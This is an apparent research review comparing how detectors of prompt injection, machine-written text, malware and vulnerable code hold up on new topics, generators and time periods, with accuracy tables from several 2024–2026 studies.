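On 100-word extracts, DeFuse caught every attack and its AUROC was at least 0.9996 on every source. On full documents, recall and AUROC stayed very high, but the threshold failed on the longer ones. A long document has more windows, and a single high-scoring window is enough to cause an alarm. If each window has a false-alarm probability p, and the windows are independent, a document with N windows has a false-alarm probability of

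1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a per-window false-positive rate of p = 0.16%, the chance of at least one false positive is about 6% for the 38 windows of a typical Enron email and 88% for the 1,335 windows of a typical government report. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the failure to length and not to the change of subject. Length clearly explains most of the failure, but the web pages had three times the false-positive rate of the Enron emails at about the same typical length. A minority of very long pages could explain this difference, or the different text may also have mattered.

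The near-perfect ranking also depends on the training and test attacks coming from the same generator. Holding out 30% of the generator's sentence patterns, triggers and other components lowered AUROC to about 0.977. DeFuse then caught 88% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%, which is still a good result for new wording. However, the held-out attacks had the same kinds of goal as the training attacks and the same basic structure of a condition and a command.

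DeFuse achieved these results without pretraining. The researchers trained its FastText word embeddings on their own data, and these did slightly better than several pretrained sentence encoders. When one generator writes all the attacks, wording alone may be enough to detect them, as with word counts on AgentDrift.

Jia and colleagues also report strong results across application areas such as shopping, coding and teaching. Their detector, AlignSentinel, uses a model's attention, which reflects how strongly each part of an input relates to the user's or developer's instructions. This lets it separate instructions that support the task from those that conflict with it, which should reduce false alarms on harmless advice like the grammar tool's. But GPT-4o generated the examples for every application area, so these results don't show how well the detector works on data from other sources.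 AlignSentinel also did well on IHEval, a separate benchmark. That is better evidence of transfer, although IHEval covers only a few kinds of injected instruction.

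## Detectors of machine-written text on new topics and new generators

A detector of machine-written text tries to determine whether a machine wrote a text, not whether its content is harmful. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) lists fake reviews, plagiarism and automated disinformation among the misuses that make such detectors necessary. A hotel review, for example, can look harmless by itself but be one of a thousand that a fraudster generated in an afternoon.

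Phishers have to ask their readers for something, which gives a classifier a fairly stable sign to learn, whereas machine-written text has no common purpose and its style can change with every new model. False alarms about machine-written text also do more personal harm, because a student accused of cheating may have no way to prove who wrote an essay, while a mail administrator can release a wrongly blocked email.

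### A plain classifier and specialised detectors

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four public benchmarks and compared it with the best detector that each benchmark's creators had reported. IntelLabs contains peer reviews of research papers. MAGE covers ten kinds of text and 27 generators (the language models that wrote the machine text). FAID contains academic writing and has a third label for text that people and models wrote together. MIRAGE covers five kinds of text and 17 generators, but has only 500 pairs of training examples.

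At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, RoBERTa caught all the reviews written by GPT-4o, while IntelLabs' own detector, Anchor, caught 63.5%. RoBERTa had an advantage in training because Anchor learns only a threshold. On MIRAGE, a RoBERTa of the same size as the specialised detector matched its AUROC of 0.934, and a larger one reached 0.963. RoBERTa was slightly behind on MAGE (0.982 against 0.990) and on familiar text in FAID (93.7% accuracy against 95.6%).

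The claim that plain fine-tuning matches specialised designs is therefore slightly overstated, but the differences are small. Shen and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated their progress by comparing new detectors with OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text without retraining it.

### A good AUROC with almost no detections

The researchers then tested each RoBERTa detector on the other benchmarks. Each cell gives AUROC, followed by recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

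| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written text. To see how this can happen, suppose 8% of human texts score above every machine-written text and the other 92% score below every one. The AUROC is 0.92, but keeping false positives to 1% puts the threshold within that top 8%, so the detector catches no machine-written text.

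AUROC could also be a misleading way to choose a detector. The detector trained on IntelLabs had a much lower AUROC on FAID (0.785), but it caught 34.0% of the machine-written text, eight times as much as the detector with the higher AUROC.

Shen and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test data, so the problem is how the detectors rank texts. Resetting the threshold, which helped the phishing classifiers on new email, would not help here.

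Ayoobi and colleagues propose a weighted AUROC in which the weight halves with every 5-percentage-point rise in the false-positive rate, so the low rates that operators can tolerate count most. They multiply it by a stability score, which falls if the false-positive rate at each test set's best threshold varies widely between sets.

### New topics and new generators

A new generator changes only the machine-written class, so it can make a detector miss more machine-written text but cannot change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. A new topic usually changes both classes.

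FAID tests new generators and new types of text both separately and together. RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.7% on familiar text and 92.7% on academic text from three new families of generator (Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It fell to 72.7% on essays for IELTS, an English-language test, with familiar generators, and to 67.7% when both the generators and the type of text were new. Topic seems to matter far more than generator here, but the essays also differ from academic writing in genre and probably in the fluency of their authors. The new generators may also write much like the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models in the training data.

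In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found larger effects from a new generator. They trained two detectors on Czech publications, mainly news and magazines, and on GPT-4o imitations of them. One was naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, using TF-IDF word counts, and the other was RobeCzech, a Czech version of RoBERTa. They also tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, on up to 100 documents from each set.

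| Test text | Word counts | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine-written text missed* | | | |
| GPT-4o (familiar) | 0.7% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.9% | 7.3% | 35.0% |
| *Human text wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Publications (familiar) | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Online news | 3.4% | 27.8% | 6.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.4% | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| School essays by native speakers | 6.2% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
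| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 66.2% | 4.0% |

The detectors still worked well on text from a smaller model made by the same company as the training generator, but they did worse on text from Llama. The detector built on the pretrained model RobeCzech identified Llama text much better than the one based on word counts, but it mislabelled human text as machine-written more often on most new kinds of human writing.

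RobeCzech's performance on the school essays depended partly on their non-breaking spaces, which did not occur in the training data. Replacing them with ordinary spaces raised the false-positive rate from 28.4% to 57.6%. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat rare symbols as a sign of human writing. Adding random symbols and spaces to texts during both training and use cut the false-positive rate on the thesis abstracts from 66% to 35%.

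*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) gives a clearer comparison of pretrained and unpretrained models, because some of them did equally well on familiar text. It used two collections of answers to questions: HC3, where the machine answers came from ChatGPT, and ELI5, where they came from Mistral-7B. It matched the lengths of human and machine answers so that the models could not use length as a shortcut. The table gives AUROC.

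| Model | HC3 → HC3 | HC3 → ELI5 | ELI5 → ELI5 | ELI5 → HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, not pretrained | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.931 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.974 | 0.9998 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |

The ConvNet and RoBERTa were almost tied on familiar text, but RoBERTa was 12 to 14 points better on the other collection. This is good evidence that pretraining helps with ranking, although RoBERTa is at least 25 times larger and processes longer stretches of text. Much of the change between the collections is in the generator, because 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, though Baidya and colleagues describe the test as a change of domain.

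The models also made different kinds of errors. On ELI5, the ConvNet trained on HC3 gave machine-written answers an average score of 0.53, so it missed many of them. DeBERTa gave them an average of 0.9997, but it gave human answers 0.85. Its accuracy of 57% on balanced data implies that, despite its pretraining, it flagged about 85% of the human answers as machine-written.

### Human text scored as almost certainly machine-written

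Shen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in MAGE. They trained RoBERTa on nine kinds of text and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind with the same pool of generators. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 58.8%, compared with 80.1% on MAGE's standard test set. Recall ranged from 86.6% on arguments from a Reddit debating forum to 27.4% on news. The loss looks much smaller when measured by average AUROC, which was 0.934, compared with 0.982 on the standard test set.

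The ten tests together contained 5,000 human and 5,000 machine-written texts. RoBERTa gave 99.4% of them a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident classifications were correct. Of the roughly 3,100 confident errors, 3,019 were human texts classified as machine-written with a score of 0.95 or higher, which is 60.4% of all the human texts. The detector rarely misclassified machine-written text as human.

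AUROC stayed high because most machine-written texts scored even closer to 1. A sum z of 3.5 converts to a score of 0.97, and a z of 9 converts to 0.9999. The two scores are easy to rank, but a threshold of 0.95 flags both. An operator who kept a threshold set on familiar text could therefore accuse most of the human authors in a new field, based on scores that look nearly certain.

### More training data or a few labelled examples

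Pooling the benchmarks did not reliably improve detection. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks and tested them on the fourth, trying several ways of mixing the data. On MIRAGE, the best mixture raised AUROC to 0.868, compared with 0.828 for the best detector trained on one benchmark. On FAID, the best mixture reached 0.828, below the 0.920 of the detector trained on MIRAGE alone. On MAGE, no mixture exceeded 0.610. OpenAI's 2019 detector reached 0.725 there, probably because MAGE includes text from generators of GPT-2's era.

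The researchers next tried adapting RoBERTa to a new kind of text with 10 human and 10 machine-written examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on so few examples can easily overfit, so they used meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. They trained only a small classification layer and LoRA additions, about 0.7% of the full model. Training repeated these steps 2,000 times:

1. Take 10 examples of each class from a familiar kind of text.
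2. Make three small training updates to a temporary copy of the added weights.
3. Measure the copy's errors on other examples of the same kind.
4. Change the original weights in the direction that would have reduced those errors, averaged over several kinds of text.

This produces starting weights from which three updates should be enough. For a new kind of text, the detector repeats only the first two steps, using examples from that text.

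The second remedy combines the original score p with the adapted score q:

combined score = w·p + (1 − w)·q, where w = 2|p − 0.5|

The weight w is large when the original detector is confident. Suppose a human-written text has p = 0.97 and q = 0.10. Then w is 0.94 and the combined score is about 0.92. A machine-written text with p = 0.999 and q = 0.90 keeps a score of about 0.999. The human-written text moves down the ranking, but a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it as machine-written.

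| Detector on MAGE | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original, familiar kinds of text | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| Original, held-out kinds | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Adapted with 10 examples per class | 0.938 | 62.5% |
| Combined scores | 0.947 | 69.0% |

Adaptation recovered about a sixth of the lost recall, and the combination recovered about half. The combination improved AUROC on all ten kinds of text, but recall on answers from the ELI5 forum fell from 66.2% to 63.6%, so Shen and colleagues' statement that it improved results on all ten is true only of AUROC. They chose the formula for w because it gave the best results among several options, so its advantage may be smaller on other data.

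In a test on HC3, the original MAGE detector caught 89.6% of machine-written text at a 1% false-positive rate. Adaptation lowered this to 86.0%, while the combination raised it to 92.1%. Results were almost the same with 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples per class, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the meta-learned starting weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on a larger labelled set can help much more. On FAID's essays, further training on the benchmark's validation examples raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%.

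### Detectors that need no labelled training

Some detectors use a pretrained language model's own predictions and never train on labelled examples. A basic version measures how surprising a text is to the model:

surprise = −(1/N) Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words)

A word that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. Machine-written text tends to score low because language models usually generate probable words. The score also depends on the topic, so newer methods correct for the topic's effect. Binoculars, for example, divides the text's score by a measure of how much two language models' predictions differ on that text.

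This approach avoids fitting the topics of a labelled training set. *WaveDetect* (2026) tested detectors on new topics and found that the trained detectors RoBERTa and RADAR had an average AUROC of about 0.42, worse than chance. Binoculars did better overall, but its performance was markedly worse on legal text.

Rewriting causes a different problem for detectors. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, prepared four versions of each of 1,800 texts: a human original, a text that a model wrote directly, the model's rewrite of its own text, and its rewrite of the human original. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, neither of which needs training on labelled data.

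| Detector | Written by a model | Model's text, rewritten | Human text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Whether the low figures in the last column are failures depends on the purpose of the test. A teacher who forbids any use of AI would want a detector to flag AI-polished essays, but one who lets students polish their own work with AI would not. This is a change in labelling rules, like the disagreement over whether spam counts as phishing.

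The same ambiguity affects MAGE's paraphrasing test, which labels all paraphrases as machine-written, including those of human originals. RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.969 on new topics with text by GPT-4 to 0.782 after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased every text. However, paraphrasing can also make machine-written text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026).

### Formal and non-native writers

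Detectors that look for predictable text can penalise people who write predictably. Al Ali and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. Plagramme did clearly better when Al Ali and colleagues ran it on the same essays. It flagged none of the American students' essays, but still wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 essays by Chinese students (23.1%).

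One study of detectors found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. A language model predicted the text of non-native writers' essays less well than that of native pupils' essays, probably because Czech grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on about 105,000 documents written before 2023 by non-native writers of English. At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the documents as machine-written, the MAGE detector 16.7%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and OpenAI's RoBERTa 93.1%. A method based on word ranks flagged every document. Some of this range is an artefact of converting very different scores to a common scale and applying one threshold to all of them. The study also had no comparison group of native writers.

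Their test of human editing is more informative because the author and content stayed the same. After professional editors corrected the English, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose to 31.6%, while the MAGE detector's fell to 7.6%. A change in style alone can therefore make a detector more or less likely to flag human writing as machine-written.

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) argues that the feature that helps a detector recognise new generators also causes false alarms on formal writing. A pretrained model represents how typical a text is even before fine-tuning. A probe on this unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.752 on new generators, compared with 0.831 after full fine-tuning, so about three quarters of the above-chance performance came from pretraining. When Smirnov compared human and machine texts that were equally typical by this internal measure, the fine-tuned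 detector's AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

Careful human prose is also typical, and the same detector often mistook it for machine-written text. At its default threshold, it flagged 70% of formal essays by native speakers. At a threshold that caught 90% of text from new generators, it flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections. Essays by non-native speakers were easier to separate from machine-written text, so Smirnov sees formality as the main problem, not a writer's first language.

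Smirnov tried several ways of removing the bias, but each either left it in place, moved it to another group or worsened detection of text from new generators. The accompanying proofs assume that a detector's score for human text depends only on typicality, so a detector that uses other evidence may not have the same limit.

### The newest results

Some recent detectors do far better on both kinds of error. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector, on 24 benchmarks. It caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Gemini 4 Carbon, given only instructions, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Many of the benchmarks were public before these systems were trained, but accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most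 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction.

These results suggest that a detector can recognise text from new generators and still be fair to human writers. They do less to explain why Pangram succeeds, since its training data could cover many of the topics and generators in the tests.

Detectors that agree on a benchmark can also disagree in use. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 from newer models, and neither made an error. But in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles. Pangram labelled 108 of those articles machine-written while GPTZero labelled them human. Without a record of how the journalists wrote the articles, we cannot tell which detector was wrong.

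## Malware and vulnerable code, where the input is not ordinary prose

Emails, prompts and essays resemble the text that language models learn from in pretraining. Programs are harder to classify because the evidence of harm lies in what they do when they run. A malware detector looks for programs written to do harm, while a vulnerability detector looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit in well-meant programs.

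### Turning a program into text

Developers can give a language model a program in several forms.

| Input | Typical content | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program as its author wrote it | Rarely available for malware |
| Disassembly or decompiled code | Processor instructions, or source code reconstructed from them | Most names and comments are gone |
| Feature description | File size, imported functions, randomness of the bytes | Attackers can change it without changing what the program does |
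| Behaviour report | Files created, settings changed, connections opened | Nearly empty if the malware detects the test environment |

A behaviour report is the log from running a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Pretraining seems especially likely to help with these reports because public writing about security explains why malware copies itself to the startup folder, which is so that it runs again after a restart. Such writing offers little help with a count of how often each byte value occurs in a file. Source code is also common in pretraining text, but a vulnerability can be a single missing check in otherwise ordinary code.

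### Why malware detectors get worse with age

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes three reasons why malware changes. Malware writers fix bugs and add features. New compilers and software libraries alter the resulting files even when the source code is unchanged. Some writers also compress, encrypt or rewrite their code to avoid detection. A detector may therefore have to classify altered members of a known family (a group of related malware programs) as well as new families.

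*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an Android malware classifier whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of its training period. Splitting training and test data by date can expose such a decline, but only if the dates are accurate. Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10% of their samples because the creation date in the file conflicted with the date it was first submitted to VirusTotal, a public scanning service.

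### Trident: rules written by a language model

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) first asked Gemini 3 Pro to classify 1,000 behaviour reports directly. It caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. One harmless program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which Gemini flagged as suspicious. When the researchers wrote a rule to detect this behaviour, it matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs (2.3%), so the behaviour was unusual but not a reliable sign of malware.

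Their system uses the language model mainly to propose rules that they can check in this way:

1. Gemini analyses the behaviour reports of 4,307 known malware samples and writes 13,998 rules for suspicious behaviour.
2. The researchers keep the 8,648 rules that run properly, match the sample they came from and flag none of the 7,006 harmless programs.
3. They group rules with similar names, since many describe the same behaviour. This leaves 2,396 groups.
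4. A new file counts as harmless if no rule matches and as malicious if more than six groups match. In between, Gemini decides from the report.

The complete system, Trident, adds a conventional classifier built from decision trees, which uses static features (those available without running the file). Trident reaches its final verdict by majority vote among this classifier, the rules and Gemini, with a special procedure for ties.

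Saul and colleagues tested Trident on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs that each have a date. They trained on data up to September 2019, chose settings using October's data, and measured performance until September 2020. The table gives monthly averages.

| Detector | Evidence | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurlux, a neural network without general pretraining | Behaviour | 92.5% | 0.97% |
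| Gemini's rules alone | Behaviour | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Gemini's rules, with Gemini deciding unclear cases | Behaviour | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Decision trees | Static features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | Static features | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | Both | 96.4% | 0.03% |

If 1% of files were malicious, about 97% of Trident's alarms would be correct, compared with 90% for the decision trees and 10% for Gemini on its own.

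The decision trees' F1 fell from about 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's ended where it began. The next table shows the share of malware that the trees and the rules (with Gemini deciding unclear cases) missed in selected months.

| Month | Malware from new families | Trees, known families | Trees, new families | Rules, known families | Rules, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
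| January 2020 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| April 2020 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 3.4% | 16.8% |

Known families had more effect on the overall result than new ones, although Saul and colleagues credit the rules' stability to better performance on new families. The rules did have an advantage on new families in almost every month. In September 2020, the trees missed about 17.1% of all malware and the rules missed 5.4%. Known families account for roughly 10 points of that 12-point gap, evidently because their files had changed more than their behaviour.

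The comparison with Neurlux comes closest to isolating the value of pretraining, because both methods used behaviour reports. Neurlux had a slightly higher F1 for the first six months, then fell behind while the rules' F1 held steady. The researchers suggest that general knowledge helps a language model avoid relying on accidental patterns. For example, in another dataset the word "Spotify" occurred only in malware, so a conventional classifier would learn it as a warning sign. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also screened the rules against thousands of harmless programs, which could account for some of the stability.

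Gemini may have encountered BODMAS in pretraining, so the team repeated the rule-writing step with malware from 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 test samples, close to the 94.2% on BODMAS, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the BODMAS result. However, the researchers describe no split by date in this test and had no new harmless programs, so the test did not measure drift or false alarms on current software.

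Results from Alam and colleagues suggest that the conventional baseline could have been stronger. They trained XGBoost, another decision-tree method, on three months of BODMAS. It missed 1.2% of malware between April and September 2020, while Trident's trees missed 3% to 17% over the same period. XGBoost had a higher false-positive rate, at 0.30%, and the two studies used different subsets of the data. Even so, two more months of labelled files might remove much of the problem that Trident solves.

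Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more to produce. Most of the malware that the rules missed had short reports, because it had crashed or had probably recognised the sandbox and hidden its behaviour.

### Updating a classifier without a language model

The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent files, but correct labels arrive late because sandboxes have queues and human analysts are scarce. Pseudo-labelling uses the classifier's own confident predictions as labels instead. The danger is self-poisoning, where a classifier mistakes a new kind of malware for harmless software, trains on that mistake, and then repeats it more confidently. In tests by Alam and colleagues on EMBER, a set of Windows programs, one self-training method ended up flagging 91.8% of harmless files as malware.

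Their method, ADAPT, sets separate confidence thresholds for the two classes and updates them every month:

new threshold = λ · average confidence this month + (1 − λ) · starting threshold

On one Android dataset, the starting thresholds for XGBoost were 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malware. If λ is 0.5 and the apps predicted to be malware have an average confidence of 0.80, the malware threshold rises to 0.75. If drift lowers that average to 0.66, the threshold drops to 0.68, so the classifier can still learn from new malware it is less sure about. The threshold for harmless apps stays high because malware often imitates them.

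ADAPT then creates variations by replacing some of a file's features with values from other files of the same class. It discards a variation if the classifier's prediction no longer matches the label. It also blends pairs of files and their labels, which makes the classifier less overconfident. Finally, it retrains on all the data together. The table gives F1 for XGBoost on later data.

| Dataset | No updates | ADAPT | Retrained with true labels |
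|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| PDF files | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

ADAPT helped most where drift was severe but did not solve the problem. On Drebin, XGBoost with ADAPT still missed 57% of malware. On APIGraph, ADAPT cut the share of malware missed from 43% to 22% but raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 2.3%.

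Active learning selects a small number of files for labelling, choosing those the classifier is least certain about. With 50 labels a month, it raised XGBoost's F1 to 81.3% on Drebin and 88.7% on APIGraph, compared with 62.5% and 79.2% for 50 files chosen at random. Adding ADAPT raised F1 by less than one point. These scores exceed those in the last column of the table, so the two experiments must differ in some other respect. The comparison still suggests that a few well-chosen labels improve the classifier more than many guessed ones.

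The monthly retraining in Saul and colleagues' study also needed true labels for only a random 1% of the previous month's files, or about 66 files on average. Trident's recall was only 0.6 points higher. An organisation that can label a few dozen files a month may not need a language model to cope with this amount of drift.

Another option is to reject uncertain cases and send them to an analyst. Transcend, a method that Kalný and colleagues used for comparison, checks how unusual a file is among known examples of its predicted class. Rejecting cases gives the analyst more work without improving the classifier, and unfamiliar malware is hard to recognise. When Alam and colleagues used a classifier's confidence to separate new malware families from known ones, the AUROC was only about 0.71. The classifier labelled 7% to 10% of the samples from new families as harmless.

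Drift detection can also show when to retrain a classifier. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, retrained classifiers only when the pattern of unlabelled files changed. Accuracy was close to that of classifiers retrained at regular intervals, with far fewer rounds of retraining, though each round still needs labels.

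### How better data lowered vulnerability scores

Vulnerability researchers usually get their labels from security fixes. For each function (a named block of code) that a fix changed, they label the old version vulnerable and the new version harmless. But a fix often also changes functions that had no flaw, so their old versions are wrongly labelled vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, reported that in six of seven earlier datasets, only 24% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable were vulnerable. In one dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions.

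The researchers built their own dataset, PrimeVul, in which a function is labelled vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or the official description of the flaw points to it. Manual checks found these labels 86% to 92% accurate. The researchers also removed duplicates, trained on the oldest 80% of changes and tested on the newest 10%. The table gives results on PrimeVul and an older dataset, BigVul, for StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained on code.

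| Training → test data | F1 | Recall at up to 0.5% FPR | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul → BigVul | 68.3% | 30.9% | 35.2% |
| BigVul → PrimeVul | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| PrimeVul → PrimeVul | 18.1% | 10.4% | 2.3% |

PrimeVul's test set has 36 harmless functions for every vulnerable one. That imbalance alone lowers F1, but recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which does not depend on the class ratio, also fell by about 90%. Training on PrimeVul recovered only part of the loss. Labels, duplicates and dates all changed at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

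### Telling a flaw from its fix

The last column of that table comes from a stricter test. A model has to flag a vulnerable function but not the fixed version, which may differ by a single line. Both versions have nearly the same names and style, so recognising the project does not help the model tell them apart.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave this test to much newer models, using 1,000 pairs of functions from PrimeVul and other sources. The models saw one function at a time. The share of functions each model flagged can be calculated from the published results for pairs.

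| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Pairs classified correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25.4% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 56% | 20.7% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 17.7% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11.1% | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 73% | 8.2% | 0.608 |
| *A program that flags everything* | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.667 |

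GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, but flagging every function would have scored almost as high. The share of correct pairs can also mislead, because a program that flags each function at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of pairs right, or 25% for a coin toss. It gets just as many pairs backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs, which leaves 22% for Grok, 16% for Claude, 9% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the coin toss. The result was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models they tested. Most models usually gave both versions of a function the same verdict.

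*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) also found frequent false alarms on single functions. Leading general models had false-positive rates of 15% to 46%, while a specialised model had a rate of 9.7% and a higher F1 score than any of them.

### Shortcuts and missing context

A detector can fail because it learned the wrong evidence or because the right evidence lies outside the function it is examining. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives an example of the second problem from the software library TensorFlow Lite. A function divides a size by a number called `num_splits`, so the program crashes if that number is zero. The function is safe only if every part of the program that calls it checks the number first, which a detector cannot determine from the function alone.

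The researchers found that more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets, including many labelled harmless, can't be classified reliably without context from outside the function. Yet detectors scored well on these datasets. A simple classifier using only word counts did about as well as the leading detectors, so shortcuts such as variable names probably explain much of the detectors' success.

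The two problems need different tests and remedies. Renaming variables leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so a detector whose prediction changes was relying on the names. More varied training data might then help, although Risse and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained on such altered code adapted only to those particular alterations. If context is missing, the detector needs the calling code, because more training on isolated functions cannot supply it.

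The paired test removes most shortcuts based on names, but it does not supply context, so some pairs may be impossible to judge. It also leaves length as a possible shortcut, because fixes usually add code. The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs.

The researchers trained linear probes on open models to see whether the models had usable information that their verdicts did not reflect. On pairs of nearly equal length, a typical probe ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time, compared with 64% for word counts. The verdicts of six of these models scored only 50% to 57% on the full set of pairs. But where the fix had removed code, the typical probe fell to 55%. It had mostly learned to recognise added code, which is a weak basis for judging an unfamiliar program.

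### New projects, languages and whole programs

Code from a new project differs in coding style, libraries and program structure. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) notes that an earlier study, DiverseVul, found transfer to new projects difficult. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) introduces a training method that beat its competitors when trained on one of two datasets, Devign and DiverseVul, and tested on the other. Those results are hard to interpret because Ding and colleagues found that only 24% of Devign's vulnerable labels were correct, so a model could transfer well even if its predictions didn't match most of those labels.

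*VulnLLM-R* (2025) presents a specialised model trained to reason about code before giving a verdict. In Python, its F1 on kinds of flaw absent from its training data was 0.719, close to its overall 0.723. On Java, a language it had not been trained to check, its F1 was 0.870. A version without reasoning training scored 0.727 on Java and lost 38% of its F1 on new kinds of flaw in Python, so the reasoning training seems to have helped with transfer. However, the seven-billion-parameter version classified only 7% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of flawed and fixed code correctly, or 12% when another model interpreted its answers.

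Coding agents can search the whole project, so they don't have to judge each function in isolation. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 alongside five specialised tools based on language models and four traditional tools. The two general agents had the highest recall on 265 known vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities were already public, so the models may have learned about some of them in pretraining.

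The researchers also ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects or modules and examined 6,442 of the warnings. About nine in ten were false. That figure combines very different tools. The lowest share of false warnings for any one tool was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

Missing context was no longer the main cause of false warnings. Of 5,896 false warnings, the researchers attributed 861 to context that a tool had cut off and 3,734 to misjudging the role of a point in the program, for example by treating a safe operation as dangerous. These counts include warnings from the traditional tools. Codex, which was also one of the tools under test, assigned most of the cause labels, and people checked samples.

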